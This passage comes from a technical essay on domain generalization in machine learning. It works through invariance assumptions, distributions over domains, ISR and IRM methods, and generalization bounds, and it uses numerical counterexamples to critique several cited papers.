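Even then, ERM may fail because of the spurious features. Suppose the label equals a feature a, and a second feature b usually agrees with a, where both are 0 or 1 in training. The rule "predict 1 if 2a + b is above 1.5" is right for all four combinations of a and b, so ERM may select it. But if b is always 3 in a new domain, the rule always predicts 1. Ahuja and colleagues prove that both ERM and the method of Arjovsky and colleagues can fail in this way when spurious features take new values. If every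 combination of invariant and spurious values in the new domain has occurred in training, both methods succeed, even with a rule that relies on the spurious feature.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion outside the linear setting, under an assumption about the support of the causal features. The result also requires "sufficient and diverse training domains", a condition the paper describes as so impractical that the guarantee is weak.

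Linear regression does not need support overlap. In an example from Arjovsky's thesis, X₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, and

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = β × Y + noise,

where both noise terms also have variance 1. Only β differs between domains. It is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other, but may be any number in an unseen one. The best rule that uses only X₂, fitted to the pooled training data, predicts about 0.06 × X₂. The table compares its mean squared error with that of the rule that predicts X₁.

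| Rule | β = 10 | β = 20 | β = −200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 × X₂ | 0.33 | 0.08 | about 337 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Arjovsky points out that using X₁ as the prediction is the only linear rule whose error stays bounded for all values of β. The rule would also remain correct if X₁ took values far outside the training range, because observations from any interval determine a straight line everywhere. A classification boundary, however, can lie anywhere in a gap between the classes, so classification needs support overlap where regression can assume linearity.

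### A distribution over domains

The flipping argument gives every domain and its twin equal probability. One can reject this premise without naming any feature that stays the same. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017, final version 2021), Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues assume, as Blanchard, Lee and Scott did in 2011, that the training domains and the unseen domain are all drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution μ over domains. They credit Baxter (1997, 2000) with this two-stage model, in which a domain is drawn at random and then examples are drawn from it. P(X) and P(Y | X) may both change from domain to domain.

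The assumption is plausible for the flow cytometry data, because almost every cell type of interest has a known tendency to score high or low on most measurements. A new patient's cells will probably show the same tendencies, even if no single measurement relates to cell type in exactly the same way in every patient.

Blanchard and colleagues judge a rule f by its average error over domains,

E(f) = average over P from μ of [ average over (X, Y) from P of the loss of f(P_X, X) ].

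The rule receives both the input X and P_X, the distribution of the unlabelled inputs in the new domain. If we treat the pair (P_X, X) as a single input, E(f) has the same form as the expected error in ordinary learning. But the training examples are not independent draws of such pairs, because all examples from one domain share the same P_X, and Blanchard and colleagues have to account for this in their proofs. They show that the average error of their method approaches the lowest possible value as the number of training domains, the number of examples in each and the size of the unlabelled test sample all grow without limit.

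A variant of Colored MNIST without digits shows what this means for invariance. Each image is a plain red or green card, and colour agrees with the label at a rate that varies between domains. The share of cards with label 1 may also vary. The accuracy of the rule "red means 1, green means 0" equals the rate of agreement, which averages 80% under each of the following distributions over domains.

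| Rate at which colour agrees with the label | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 78%, 80% or 82%, equally often | 80% | 78% |
| 60%, 80% or 100%, equally often | 80% | 60% |
| 90% in seven out of eight domains, 10% in the eighth | 80% | 10% |

In the last row, colour does not meet even the weak requirement of hypothesis invariance if the two labels are equally common, because a red card most likely has label 1 in seven domains and label 0 in the eighth. The cards have no other feature to use. A learner that has seen enough domains can still achieve 80% on average by following colour. So if a good average counts as a solution, Shen and colleagues' claim that there is no solution without invariant information is false.

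According to Arjovsky, no method does better than ERM on average in the long run if training and test domains come from the same distribution and nothing else is known about them. He doubts that these conditions are common, because we usually have few training domains and often know a good deal about how they differ. In his regression example, a user who worries about β = −200 is worried about a domain that comes from a different distribution than the two training domains.

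A high average accuracy also does not guarantee high accuracy in any one domain. If the average is 80%, accuracy can be 50% or lower in up to 40% of domains, with the maximum reached when it is 50% in those domains and 100% in the rest. A hospital that uses a diagnostic model needs it to be accurate for its own patients, but with the same average across hospitals, the model could be wrong for nearly all patients at one hospital in eight.

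The lowest possible average error can still be high. If μ makes every domain and its twin equally likely, the best average accuracy is 50%, and a method that approaches the optimum approaches 50%. The cards are predictable only because μ gives more probability to domains in which red means 1 than to the others. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* makes the same point in general terms. Even when training and test data are drawn at random, a guarantee needs assumptions that relate what the learner has observed to what it will face.

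*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a formal example, for models that may predict a set of labels instead of a single one. Its negative results suggest that, without restrictions on the domains, no number of training domains can ensure that every candidate rule performs about as well on new domains as on the observed ones. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution in every domain, with the same covariance apart from a scale factor, then enough training domains do ensure this for linear rules, whatever the distribution over domains. The class centres may still differ between domains, so the assumption fixes the form of the distributions without requiring a particular feature to be invariant.

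Blanchard and colleagues prove that their optimal rule is as good as the best rule for almost every individual domain, not only on average, if P_X determines P(Y | X). In this special case, the unlabelled inputs are enough to work out how to label them. For example, suppose that every hospital's device adds its own constant c to a reading, so that healthy patients have the reading c and sick ones c + 2. A reading of 11 means "sick" where c is 9 and "healthy" where c is 11, so no fixed threshold works everywhere. But in any hospital with patients of both kinds, the sick ones are those above the hospital's average reading.

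In this example, the raw reading is not invariant, but the label has the same relation in every hospital to the difference between the reading and the hospital's average. The assumption is therefore conditional invariance again, for a feature that depends on the whole domain. It also excludes twins. A hospital where healthy patients had the higher readings would have the same kind of unlabelled data but need the opposite rule. Blanchard and colleagues do not assume this condition in general, although they note that it is implicit when an expert sorts cells by looking only at a plot of the unlabelled measurements. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that existing work had not settled when using P_X is effective. In the stricter setting without any data from the new domain, the average reading is not available.

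A method can assume both a fixed distribution over domains and an invariant feature, as *Representation via Representations* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2020) does. Its domains are drawn at random from a fixed, finite collection, and a common signal allows good predictions in all of them, even if it is not the best predictor in any particular one. Deng and colleagues hope that training on very diverse populations will force the learner to ignore what is peculiar to each. Part of their theory concerns what happens as the number of training domains grows. The learner eventually sees every domain in the collection, so this part gives little information about a domain outside it. For unseen domains, they limit how far the inputs may differ from those of the domains already seen.

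### Which claim about invariance survives

Another kind of regularity is a limit on the distance between domains. Arjovsky discusses it for adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered so slightly that people hardly notice. A simple version uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Since "the rule is right" is an event, a rule's accuracy can differ between two domains by at most this distance. In Colored MNIST, the distance between the unseen domain and the training domain with 90% agreement is 0.8, and the colour rule's accuracy falls by the full 80 percentage points. If all unseen domains were known to be within 0.1 of that training domain, the colour rule would be right at least 80% of the time in each of them and would be a better choice than shape.

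Assumptions of this kind limit a model's possible error in the unseen domain without determining its exact value. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* computes the tightest upper limit on this error that follows from assumptions about how the domains are related.

The flipping argument therefore supports the claim that "generalisation needs invariance" if this means that some regularity must connect the unseen domain with the training domains. The claim is too strong if it means that some feature must have the same relation to the label in every domain, as the coloured cards show. Such a feature is one form that the regularity can take, and a fixed distribution over domains is another. One could also call this distribution invariant, since it stays the same while the domains change, but it is a property of the whole collection of domains, and no representation can extract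 it from a single image.

A promise about every single domain does require a weak form of invariance, at least when both labels are equally common. Suppose that a fixed rule beats chance in every domain. Let s be the share of examples with label 1 for which it answers 1, and t the share of examples with label 0 for which it answers 0. Its accuracy is (s + t)/2, so s + t must be greater than 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is 1 when the rule answers 1 is

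s / (s + 1 − t),

which is above one half exactly when s + t is greater than 1. The same holds for the answer 0. In every domain, the most likely label is therefore the one that the rule predicts, and the rule's own answer is a feature that satisfies hypothesis invariance. Anyone who expects a fixed model to beat chance in every such domain is assuming that a feature of this kind exists, whereas someone who only needs a good average can do without it.

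## Judging whether the training domains reveal what is invariant

The training domains may not show which feature has a stable relation to the label, even if such a feature exists. Suppose every training image shows either a black cat or a white dog. The rules "black animals are cats" and "animals with a cat's outline are cats" then make the same predictions in every training domain, and more images of the same kind would not help a learner choose between them. The outline rule is not identifiable from these domains because the colour rule fits them equally well, even though the colour rule fails on white cats.

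A learner can tell that a feature is unstable if it changes between two training domains, but a feature that stays the same across all of them may still change in an unseen domain. How much the learner can rule out therefore depends on which features happen to change between its training domains.

### Three kinds of features

The example of black cats and white dogs comes from *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity* by Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026). They treat each coordinate of a representation as one feature and sort the coordinates into three groups.

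- An invariant feature has the same distribution in all training domains and in every possible unseen domain.
- A spuriously invariant feature has the same distribution in all training domains but a different one in at least one possible unseen domain.
- A domain-variant feature has different distributions in at least two training domains.

Every coordinate belongs to exactly one group, so any feature vector is a unique sum of an invariant, a spuriously invariant and a domain-variant part. A learner can recognise the domain-variant features by comparing its training domains, but it cannot tell invariant features from spuriously invariant ones.

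Wang, Bai and colleagues present colour as a spuriously invariant feature in an example where cats are black and dogs are white in training, but the colours are swapped in the unseen domain. However, their definitions require only marginal invariance, which colour also satisfies in Colored MNIST. If half of the animals are cats, then half of the animals are black in both training and the unseen domain. Colour is then invariant under the definitions, even though its relation to the label has reversed. How the definitions classify both colour and shape depends on the share of cats.

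| Cats in training | Cats in the unseen domain | Black animals in training | Black animals in the unseen domain | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | invariant | invariant |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | spuriously invariant | invariant |
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 30% | spuriously invariant | spuriously invariant |

Only the second row gives the intended result. In the third row, even shape fails the test, because cat-shaped animals are more common in the unseen domain. A definition based on P(Z | Y) would give the intended result in all three rows, because cats are always black in training and never black in the unseen domain, but always cat-shaped in both.

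### What the five terms of the bound measure

From this split, Wang, Bai and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error in any unseen domain:

error in the unseen domain ≤ T₁ + L × (T₂/3 + T₃/3 + T₄/3 + T₅).

L is a constant that depends on how one measures error. The other terms have the following meanings.

- T₁ is a weighted average of the model's errors in the training domains.
- T₂ is the distance between the unseen domain and the nearest distribution within the reach of the training domains, measured on the domain-variant features. A distribution is within reach if its weighted average distance from the training domains is no larger than the largest distance between two of them.
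- T₃ is that largest distance between two training domains, again measured on the domain-variant features.
- T₄ is the possible damage from spuriously invariant features. It multiplies how much their distribution changes in the unseen domain by how strongly a model of the chosen type can respond to them.
- T₅ is the average disagreement between the labelling rules of the training domains and that of the unseen domain. It is zero under covariate shift.

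The distances in T₂ and T₃ count a shift only to the extent that it would affect some model of the chosen type. A learner can estimate T₁ and T₃ from its training data, but T₂, T₄ and T₅ depend on the unseen domain. The bound also assumes that the invariant features fully determine the label. This excludes noisy labels and, as Wang, Bai and colleagues acknowledge, any case where domain-specific features improve the prediction.

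The example of the balanced cats and dogs shows that the bound cannot hold exactly as stated. The colour rule makes no mistakes in training, so T₁ is zero. Colour and shape are both invariant under the definitions, so no features contribute to T₂, T₃ or T₄. Shape determines the label in the same way in every domain, so T₅ is also zero. The bound therefore implies zero error in a domain where the colour rule misclassifies every animal.

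The problem is that the definitions apply to one coordinate at a time. Colour and shape each keep their distribution, but the combinations in which they occur change. If the definitions instead required a stable joint distribution, the invariant group could include either colour or shape but not both, so the split would no longer be unique.

Wang, Bai and colleagues use the bound to compare two common strategies. Aligning the training domains' features removes T₂ and T₃. Domain augmentation, which changes training examples to resemble examples from additional domains, can reduce T₄. For example, recolouring the animals in some training images would make colour vary in training and reveal that it is unreliable. If augmentation changes only features that already vary, T₄ stays the same and T₃ may grow.

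The definitions also imply that alignment carries a risk this comparison leaves out. After perfect alignment, no feature differs between the training domains. A feature that differed before alignment, and still changes in the unseen domain, is now spuriously invariant. Alignment can therefore remove the difference that would have shown the feature was not invariant, while T₂ and T₃ fall to zero.

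### Recovering the invariant features step by step

In simple models, one can calculate how many training domains are enough to expose all spurious features. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) does this for two classes, labelled 1 and −1, with Gaussian features. Within each class, the d_c invariant features have the same mean and variance in every domain, while the means and variances of the d_s spurious features vary between domains. The label frequencies stay the same, and the class means for label −1 are the negatives of those for label 1. The learner receives only a linear mixture of these features, but it has unlimited data from each training domain.

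Their first method, ISR-Mean, has four steps.

1. Compute the mean input of the positive examples in each training domain.
2. Apply principal component analysis to these means. This finds perpendicular directions and measures how much the means vary along each of them.
3. Keep the d_c directions with the least variation, which is zero if there are enough domains.
4. Project all examples onto these directions and train a linear classifier on the pooled data with ERM.

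The invariant features add the same amount to the mean in every domain, so any difference between the means must come from spurious features. The method therefore discards every direction in which the means differ.

For example, suppose there are three unmixed features and only the first is invariant. The positive examples have mean (2, 1, 0) in one training domain and (2, 3, 2) in the other. The difference is (0, 2, 2), so principal component analysis finds variation only along (0, 1, 1). There is no variation along two perpendicular directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −1). The first is the invariant feature. The second is the second feature minus the third, which averages 1 − 0 = 1 in the first domain and 3 − 2 = 1 in the second, so it looks perfectly invariant even though both features it combines are spurious.

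Adding a third domain with the mean (2, −1, 4) shows that the direction is spurious, because the second feature minus the third averages −1 − 4 = −5 there. Principal component analysis of the three means gives variances of 4, 4/3 and 0, and the only direction with zero variance is (1, 0, 0).

If the third domain is instead the unseen one, the learner has no basis for choosing between the two directions or any combination of them. The accuracies below are for the case where each feature has a variance of 1 within each class and both classes are equally common. Each rule predicts the label 1 if the quantity is positive.

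| Quantity | Both training domains | Third domain |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 4x₁ + x₂ − x₃ | 98.3% | 76.0% |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₃ | 95.8% | 4.2% |

The second rule is the most accurate a learner could build from the two apparently invariant directions. The third rule shows what could happen if the learner knew that only one feature was invariant and picked a single direction with zero variation. The quantity this rule uses averages 3 for positive examples in both training domains but −3 in the third domain.

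### How many domains this takes

E training domains give at most E − 1 independent differences between means. ISR-Mean therefore needs at least d_s + 1 domains to expose d_s spurious features, which is three in the example.

Having enough domains does not help if they are too much alike. Suppose the third domain had the mean (2, 5, 4) instead. The second feature minus the third would again average 1, because this mean lies on the line through the other two. Adding more domains on that line would not remove the false direction. Wang, Si and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no domain's spurious means are a weighted combination of those of the other domains, with weights that sum to 1.

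Their second method, ISR-Cov, compares variances and covariances instead of means. Suppose both spurious features have a variance of 1 in one domain and 4 in another, while the invariant feature has a variance of 1 in both. The variance differs between the domains by 3 for each spurious feature and by 0 for the invariant one, so two domains are enough to distinguish them. Two is also the minimum, because the method works by comparing domains.

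The low number depends on assuming that all spurious features within a domain have the same variance, so a change in variance affects all of them at once. If only the second feature's variance changed from 1 to 4, the third would pass the test as invariant.

Wang, Si and colleagues compare their methods with an earlier result by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) on invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Arjovsky and colleagues' IRM method requires one classifier to be optimal in all training domains.

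| Method | Training domains needed | What must differ between them |
|---|---|---|
| IRM with linear models | d_s + 1 | The spurious means, and the variances in a stricter sense than for ISR-Cov |
| ISR-Mean | d_s + 1 | The spurious means |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | The variance shared by all spurious features |

The figure for IRM also assumes that training finds the best possible solution, which is difficult with IRM's objective. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that IRM can fail to find the invariant predictor when the model is nonlinear.

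In simulations with five spurious features and 10,000 examples per domain, ISR-Mean matched the best invariant model once it had more than five training domains. ISR-Cov matched it with two domains when the variances differed. Both results agree with the theory, but the simulated data follow nearly the same model that the proofs assume.

Wang, Si and colleagues also applied the methods to features from trained neural networks. They used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds, and treated the two backgrounds as the domains. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 62.9% with ERM to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and 82.5% with ISR-Cov. All four combinations occur in training, though some are rare, so the result reflects performance on an underrepresented group more than on an unseen domain.

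For real images, nobody knows how many spurious features there are. PACS has four domains, so a model tested on one has three for training. Differences between the three domain means can expose at most two directions, but photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches probably differ in far more than two respects. If the most recently added domain still exposes a new direction, that is a warning that the next one may well do so too.

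### Necessary and sufficient conditions

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* examines more generally what must be true for a model to be the best possible in every domain. It divides the information in an input into causal features, which determine the label up to noise, and environmental features, which are only correlated with it. It assumes that the relation between causal features and label is the same in every domain, that support overlap holds for the causal features, and that causal values which can produce the same input also lead to the same label probabilities.

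Under these assumptions, the paper proves that two conditions are necessary.

- The model is optimal in every training domain.
- The representation keeps all the information that the input contains about the invariant features. It may keep other information as well.

Both conditions are necessary, but meeting them doesn't guarantee success. If the second fails, no classifier that uses the representation can be optimal everywhere. If it holds, such a classifier exists, but the training data may not be enough to identify it. In the example of black cats and white dogs, a representation that contains only colour meets the first condition but violates the second. A representation that contains both colour and shape can meet both conditions, but the classifier may still use only colour.

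For a guarantee, a model that is optimal in every training domain must also meet one of three further conditions.

- The representation responds only to the causal features and predicts the label as well as they do.
- The training domains are "sufficient and diverse", which means that every combination of causal and environmental values occurs in at least one of them.
- The model also remains optimal on all versions of the training data that one can create without changing the invariant features.

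For the cats and dogs, the second of these conditions requires some white cats and black dogs in the training data. Recolouring the images could meet the third, but choosing to do that requires already knowing that colour is irrelevant. The paper gives traffic lights as a case where recolouring an image would change its correct label.

The paper considers it unrealistic to assume sufficient and diverse domains, and a rough count supports this. Ten types of object and five environmental features with four possible values each give 10 × 4⁵ = 10,240 combinations. The paper also notes that a learner with few training domains cannot verify any of the sufficient conditions. A method that pushes a model towards meeting them may raise the chance of success, but it may also exclude every model that would have worked.

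The guarantee depends on the theorem's other assumptions, as Colored MNIST shows. All four combinations of shape and colour occur in both training domains, and the colour rule has the lowest possible error rate in both, but it fails in the unseen domain. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that environmental features provide no further information about the label once the causal features are known. In Colored MNIST, colour is based on the label after the random flips, so it provides information about the label that shape does not.

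### How many domains are enough for a random new one

The number of training domains needed can also be calculated without identifying any invariant feature, if the training domains and the unseen domain are independent draws from the same distribution over domains. Suppose a learner has 1,000 candidate rules and plenty of data from each training domain, and chooses a rule that works well in all of them. A rule that fails in 10% of all domains works in all E training domains with probability 0.9^E. The probability that at least one such rule does so is therefore at most 1,000 × 0.9^E, which falls below 5% when E reaches 94.

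With 94 training domains, the learner can therefore be 95% confident that its rule works in at least 90% of domains. In general, a learner choosing among K rules needs about ln(K/δ)/ε domains, where ε is the failure rate and δ is the permitted risk. This number grows slowly with K, so the learner would need 160 domains for a million rules. With only three training domains, a rule that fails in 10% of all domains passes with probability 0.9³ = 73%, and one that fails in half of them passes with probability 12.5%.

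More images from the same three domains would not change these probabilities. In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish generalising to new samples within a domain from generalising to new domains. They also limit how far each domain may differ from a common reference distribution.

Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, credits Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) and Dwork and colleagues (2026) with showing that more training domains generally improve results on unseen ones. Both works assume that each domain has enough data.

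If real domains are scarce, a learner can create artificial ones. In *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, Wang, Bai and colleagues did this with MixStyle, which mixes the style statistics of images from different domains inside a network. They started with three training domains and added either one or three artificial ones without increasing the number of images. The table gives average accuracies on unseen domains.

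| Data | Three domains | Four domains | Six domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits-DG (four collections of digits) | 62.3% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| PACS | 75.1% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Office-Home | 61.9% | 62.0% | 62.8% |

Accuracy increased with the number of domains, but by less than one percentage point on Office-Home. Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest that Office-Home's original domains offered too little variety to mix. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of domains, because producing more of them also meant applying MixStyle to images from more of the original domains.

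### Large differences between training domains

Larger differences between domains are easier to detect. In Colored MNIST, a learner has to detect that colour agrees with the label less often in one training domain than in the other. With n images from each domain, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, so the true difference of 10 percentage points is twice the standard error at about 100 images per domain. If the agreement rates were 90% and 89%, reaching the same ratio would take about 7,500 images per domain.

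Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, make a stronger claim. They argue that a large shift between the training domains brings even ERM close to an invariant model. Their main theorem assumes labels without noise and a maximum difference α between any two of the E training domains, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It limits the share of training domains in which the learned rule differs noticeably from the true one. With probability 1 − δ, this share is supposed to be at most

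(1 − σ) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2E)), where σ = (α + ln 2) / ln(E − 1).

When α takes its largest permitted value, ln((E − 1)/2), σ equals 1 and the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√E. A second theorem gives the same rate for labels with limited noise.

The theorem does not support the claim, because α is only an upper limit on the shift. Domains that hardly differ also satisfy the condition for a large α, so the conclusion would apply to them too. The theorem also covers any learned rule, including a bad one. For example, if 1,000 nearly identical domains share the same true rule and a learner always predicts the opposite label, the learned rule is wrong in all of them, yet the theorem's limit for δ = 5% is 3.9% of the domains.

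Zheng and Teng motivate their claim with a regression in which z₁ causes y and z₂ equals y plus noise. If the noise in y has variance b and the noise in z₂ has variance c, ERM gives z₁ a fraction c/(b + c) of its correct weight. This fraction is high when z₂ is a noisy measurement of y, whether or not the domains differ. With b = 1, z₁ would get 97% of its correct weight from three identical domains with c = 30, but only about 90%, by Zheng and Teng's approximation, from thirty different domains with c = 1, 2, …, 30.

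Their experiment with Colored MNIST has a similar problem. They compared the usual training domains with a pair in which colour agrees with the label for 90% of images in one domain and 50% in the other. The table gives accuracies in the unseen domain.

| Method | Training domains with 90% and 80% agreement | Training domains with 90% and 50% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |

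The domains in the second pair differ more, but colour is also less useful in them. Its average agreement is 70%, below the 75% for shape, which favours shape under ERM even without any difference between the domains. Testing two domains with 70% agreement each would have separated the effect of the difference from the effect of colour being less useful. The larger gain for IRM is consistent with a benefit from the difference itself, since only IRM compares the domains.

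### Data within each domain

The calculations so far mostly assume unlimited data from each domain. In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng tries to determine how many examples N each of E domains must contain. The setting is classification with two labels, a bounded loss, a set of rules of limited complexity (a finite VC dimension) and a condition that limits how ambiguous the labels may be. Each domain may have its own best rule. To keep the average training loss within ε of what these rules achieve, the paper asks for at least

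N ≥ A/(ε²E) + B/ε,

where A depends on the size of the loss and the required confidence, and B mainly on the complexity of the rules. The first part shrinks in proportion to 1/E as domains are added, but the second remains however many domains there are.

Separate rules fitted to each domain have an average training loss no higher than that of one rule fitted to all domains, but the derivation wrongly assumes the reverse. Suppose half of the training domains are copies of the other half with the labels flipped. Separate rules can then make no mistakes, while any single rule averages 50% error, however large N and E are.

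One example per domain is sometimes enough. If the domains are independent draws from one distribution, one example from each gives an ordinary random sample from the average domain, so ERM can approach the best average error as the number of domains grows. A learner that compares domains, however, needs enough examples from each to measure what changes, such as the 100 images per domain in the calculation for Colored MNIST.

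Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, studies training with a penalty on complex models. The central assumption is stability: replacing any one training domain changes a model's average training loss by at most β. The paper claims that the expected loss in the training domains then exceeds the measured loss by at most

β × √(ln(1/δ) / (2EN)),

with probability 1 − δ. For one class of penalised models, it adds that β falls towards a minimum in proportion to 1/(λEN), where λ is the strength of the penalty.

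A coin-flip example contradicts the first of these claims. Suppose there are 100 domains with one example each, and the model gets each example wrong with probability one half. Replacing one domain changes the average error by at most 1/100, so β = 0.01. For δ = 5%, the formula limits the deviation to 0.12 percentage points. But the model has about a 46% chance of making fewer than 50 mistakes, and the measured error is then at least one percentage point too low. The proof rescales the permitted deviation without justification. The standard inequality it relies on gives a limit of about 12 percentage points here.

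Both of Zheng's papers add another term to account for error in unseen domains. This term grows with the average distance between the training domains and the unseen ones, and more data from the same training domains do not reduce it. For Colored MNIST, the second paper's formula puts this term at about 1.6 if the loss counts mistakes, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. In this example, the bound would therefore give no information about the error in the unseen domain, even with unlimited training images and a correct proof of the other term.

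## Separating invariant from specific information

Even when the training domains reveal which information is invariant, a learner still has to separate it from the rest, which is the third step in Shen and colleagues' argument. They reason that if the invariant information D^c and the specific information D^v exist but nothing can separate them, every invariant feature also contains specific information, and invariant learning has no solution. They therefore assume that D^c and D^v are independent. They add that if only part of D^c were independent of D^v, one could take that part as the true D^c.

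### What independence requires

In Colored MNIST, shape and label together (D^c) are independent of whether the colour agrees with the label (D^v), but shape and colour are not independent of each other. A learner that looked for two independent features therefore could not select shape and colour, even though the data divides cleanly into D^c and D^v.

Pooling the domains can also create a dependence between features that exists in none of the individual domains. Suppose two features are independent within each of two equally sized domains, and each feature equals 1 in 90% of the images in the first domain and 10% in the second. Both features then equal 1 in (81% + 1%) / 2 = 41% of the pooled images, whereas independence would give 25%.

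Zero covariance is a much weaker condition than independence. Let z be uniform between −1 and 1, and let s = z². Their covariance is

E[zs] − E[z] × E[s] = E[z³] − 0 = 0,

because the positive and negative values of z³ cancel out. Yet z determines s completely, and s determines z except for its sign. A training penalty on the covariance between two groups of features would treat z and s as perfectly separated.

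In a second domain, z is uniform between 0 and 1. The distribution of z differs between the domains, but that of s is the same in both. The covariance of z and s is now 1/4 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12, so it was zero in the first domain only because z was symmetric around zero there. The separation that fits the definition of Shen and colleagues is between the size of z and its sign. The size is uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains, the distribution of the sign differs between them, and the size and sign are independent within each domain. If z is the only feature that a network computes, a method that discards z because its distribution varies also discards its size, which is invariant.

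An invariant rule can exist without this independence. Suppose that in one domain of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label for 95% of the low digits but only 65% of the high ones, and that these rates differ in other domains. Whether colour agrees with the label then depends on the shape. Re-encoding the colour would not make it independent of shape and label, because the two rates would still differ. But shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain, so the shape rule works as well as before. The claim that invariant learning has no solution without this separation is therefore too strong.

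### Matching feature distributions

One family of methods looks for features with the same distribution in all training domains. In its general form, the quantity to minimise is

average training error + λ × distance between the domains' feature distributions,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. If λ is zero, this is ERM. The methods differ mainly in how they measure the distance.

Adversarial training measures domain information in the features by how well a second network, the discriminator, can predict the domain from them. For two domains of equal size, the best possible discriminator has an accuracy of 50% plus half the total variation distance between the feature distributions. In Colored MNIST, this distance between the training domains is only 0.05 when the features represent both shape and colour. Even the best discriminator would be right only 52.5% of the time, which gives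 the main network little to learn from.

Moment matching instead compares summary statistics of the features, such as their means and covariances. Different distributions can have the same statistics. Suppose a feature is −1 or 1 equally often in one domain, while in another it is 0 in three quarters of the cases and −2 or 2 in one eighth each. Both domains have mean 0 and variance 1, so a penalty on differences in mean and variance is zero, although the domains have no feature value in common. Dong and colleagues propose sorting the values from each domain and aligning them one by one. With eight examples from each domain in these proportions, the sorted values differ by 1 at every position, so the method would detect the mismatch.

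A better measure of distance does not help if marginal invariance is the wrong goal. It can be wrong when label frequencies differ, and in Colored MNIST it favours colour over shape. In the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, where Y equals X₁ plus noise, it excludes the right feature. X₁ and the noise in Y both have a variance v that doubles from 10 to 20 between the training domains. The example also includes a second feature, X₂, which equals Y plus noise of variance 1. Any linear feature a × X₁ + b × X₂ has the variance

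v × [(a + b)² + b²] + b²,

which is the same for both values of v only if a and b are both zero. Exact matching with linear features would thus leave nothing to predict from.

Dong and colleagues try to say when matching does help. They assume a distribution over domains and a loss of at most M, and limit the probability that the error on unseen domains exceeds the average error over domains by ε or more. For features Z, this probability is at most

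(M / (ε√2)) × √I(Z; D) + 2L* / ε.

I(Z; D) is the mutual information between features and domain, which is zero if the features have the same distribution in every domain. L* is the lowest average error that any classifier can achieve with these features. If I(Z; D) is zero and L* is 1%, the chance of an excess of 20 percentage points or more is at most 10%.

Dong and colleagues interpret L* as the level of label noise and conclude that matching helps when it is low. However, L* is also high if the relation between features and label changes across domains. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of domain, in which colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of images. The best colour rule then errs 40% of the time on average. Colour matches exactly across domains, but the limit is 0.8/ε, which exceeds 1 for any excess ε below 80 percentage points and so does not rule out an excess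 of that size. A low L* therefore requires features with a fairly stable relation to the label, which matching alone does not provide.

The theorem also refers to the features in all domains, but a learner can match only those in its training domains. Dong and colleagues justify matching the training domains as a substitute when the learned weights reveal little about any single one of them. To limit what the weights reveal, they also align the gradients, which are the directions in which each domain's data would change the weights. They conclude that matching only features or only gradients is not enough.

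In Colored MNIST, gradients can differ between the two domains even though both have the same share of red images. If a model under the square loss predicts 0.7 for red and −0.7 for green, the data from the domain with 90% agreement push these values towards ±0.8, and the data from the other domain push them towards ±0.6.

### Requiring one classifier to be optimal everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) compares the relation between features and label directly. Arjovsky and colleagues write it as a constrained problem, which is to choose a representation φ and a classifier w that minimise

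R_1(w ∘ φ) + … + R_N(w ∘ φ),

subject to the condition that in every training domain, no other classifier applied to φ has a lower error than w. Here w ∘ φ is the model that applies w to the output of φ.

If the loss scores predicted probabilities, we can apply the condition to each possible representation of the coloured digits. From top to bottom, the second column gives the probability of label 1 in the two training domains for a red image, a high digit, a red high digit and any image.

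| Representation | Probability of label 1 | One classifier optimal in both? | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% and 80% | No | 85% |
| Shape | 75% and 75% | Yes | 75% |
| Shape and colour | 96% and 92% | No | 85% |
| Neither | 50% and 50% | Yes | 50% |

Colour fails the condition because the best prediction for a red image differs between the domains. Shape and an empty representation both meet it, but shape has a lower error, so shape is the solution to the constrained problem.

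### The gradient penalty

The constrained problem is hard to solve, because checking the condition for one representation already means finding the best classifier in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty. In their practical version, IRMv1, φ outputs the prediction itself, and the quantity to minimise is the sum over training domains of

R_e(φ) + λ × [derivative of R_e(w × φ) with respect to w, at w = 1]².

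The number w stands in for the classifier. If multiplying all predictions by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the error in a domain, the derivative there is not zero, which adds a penalty to the training loss.

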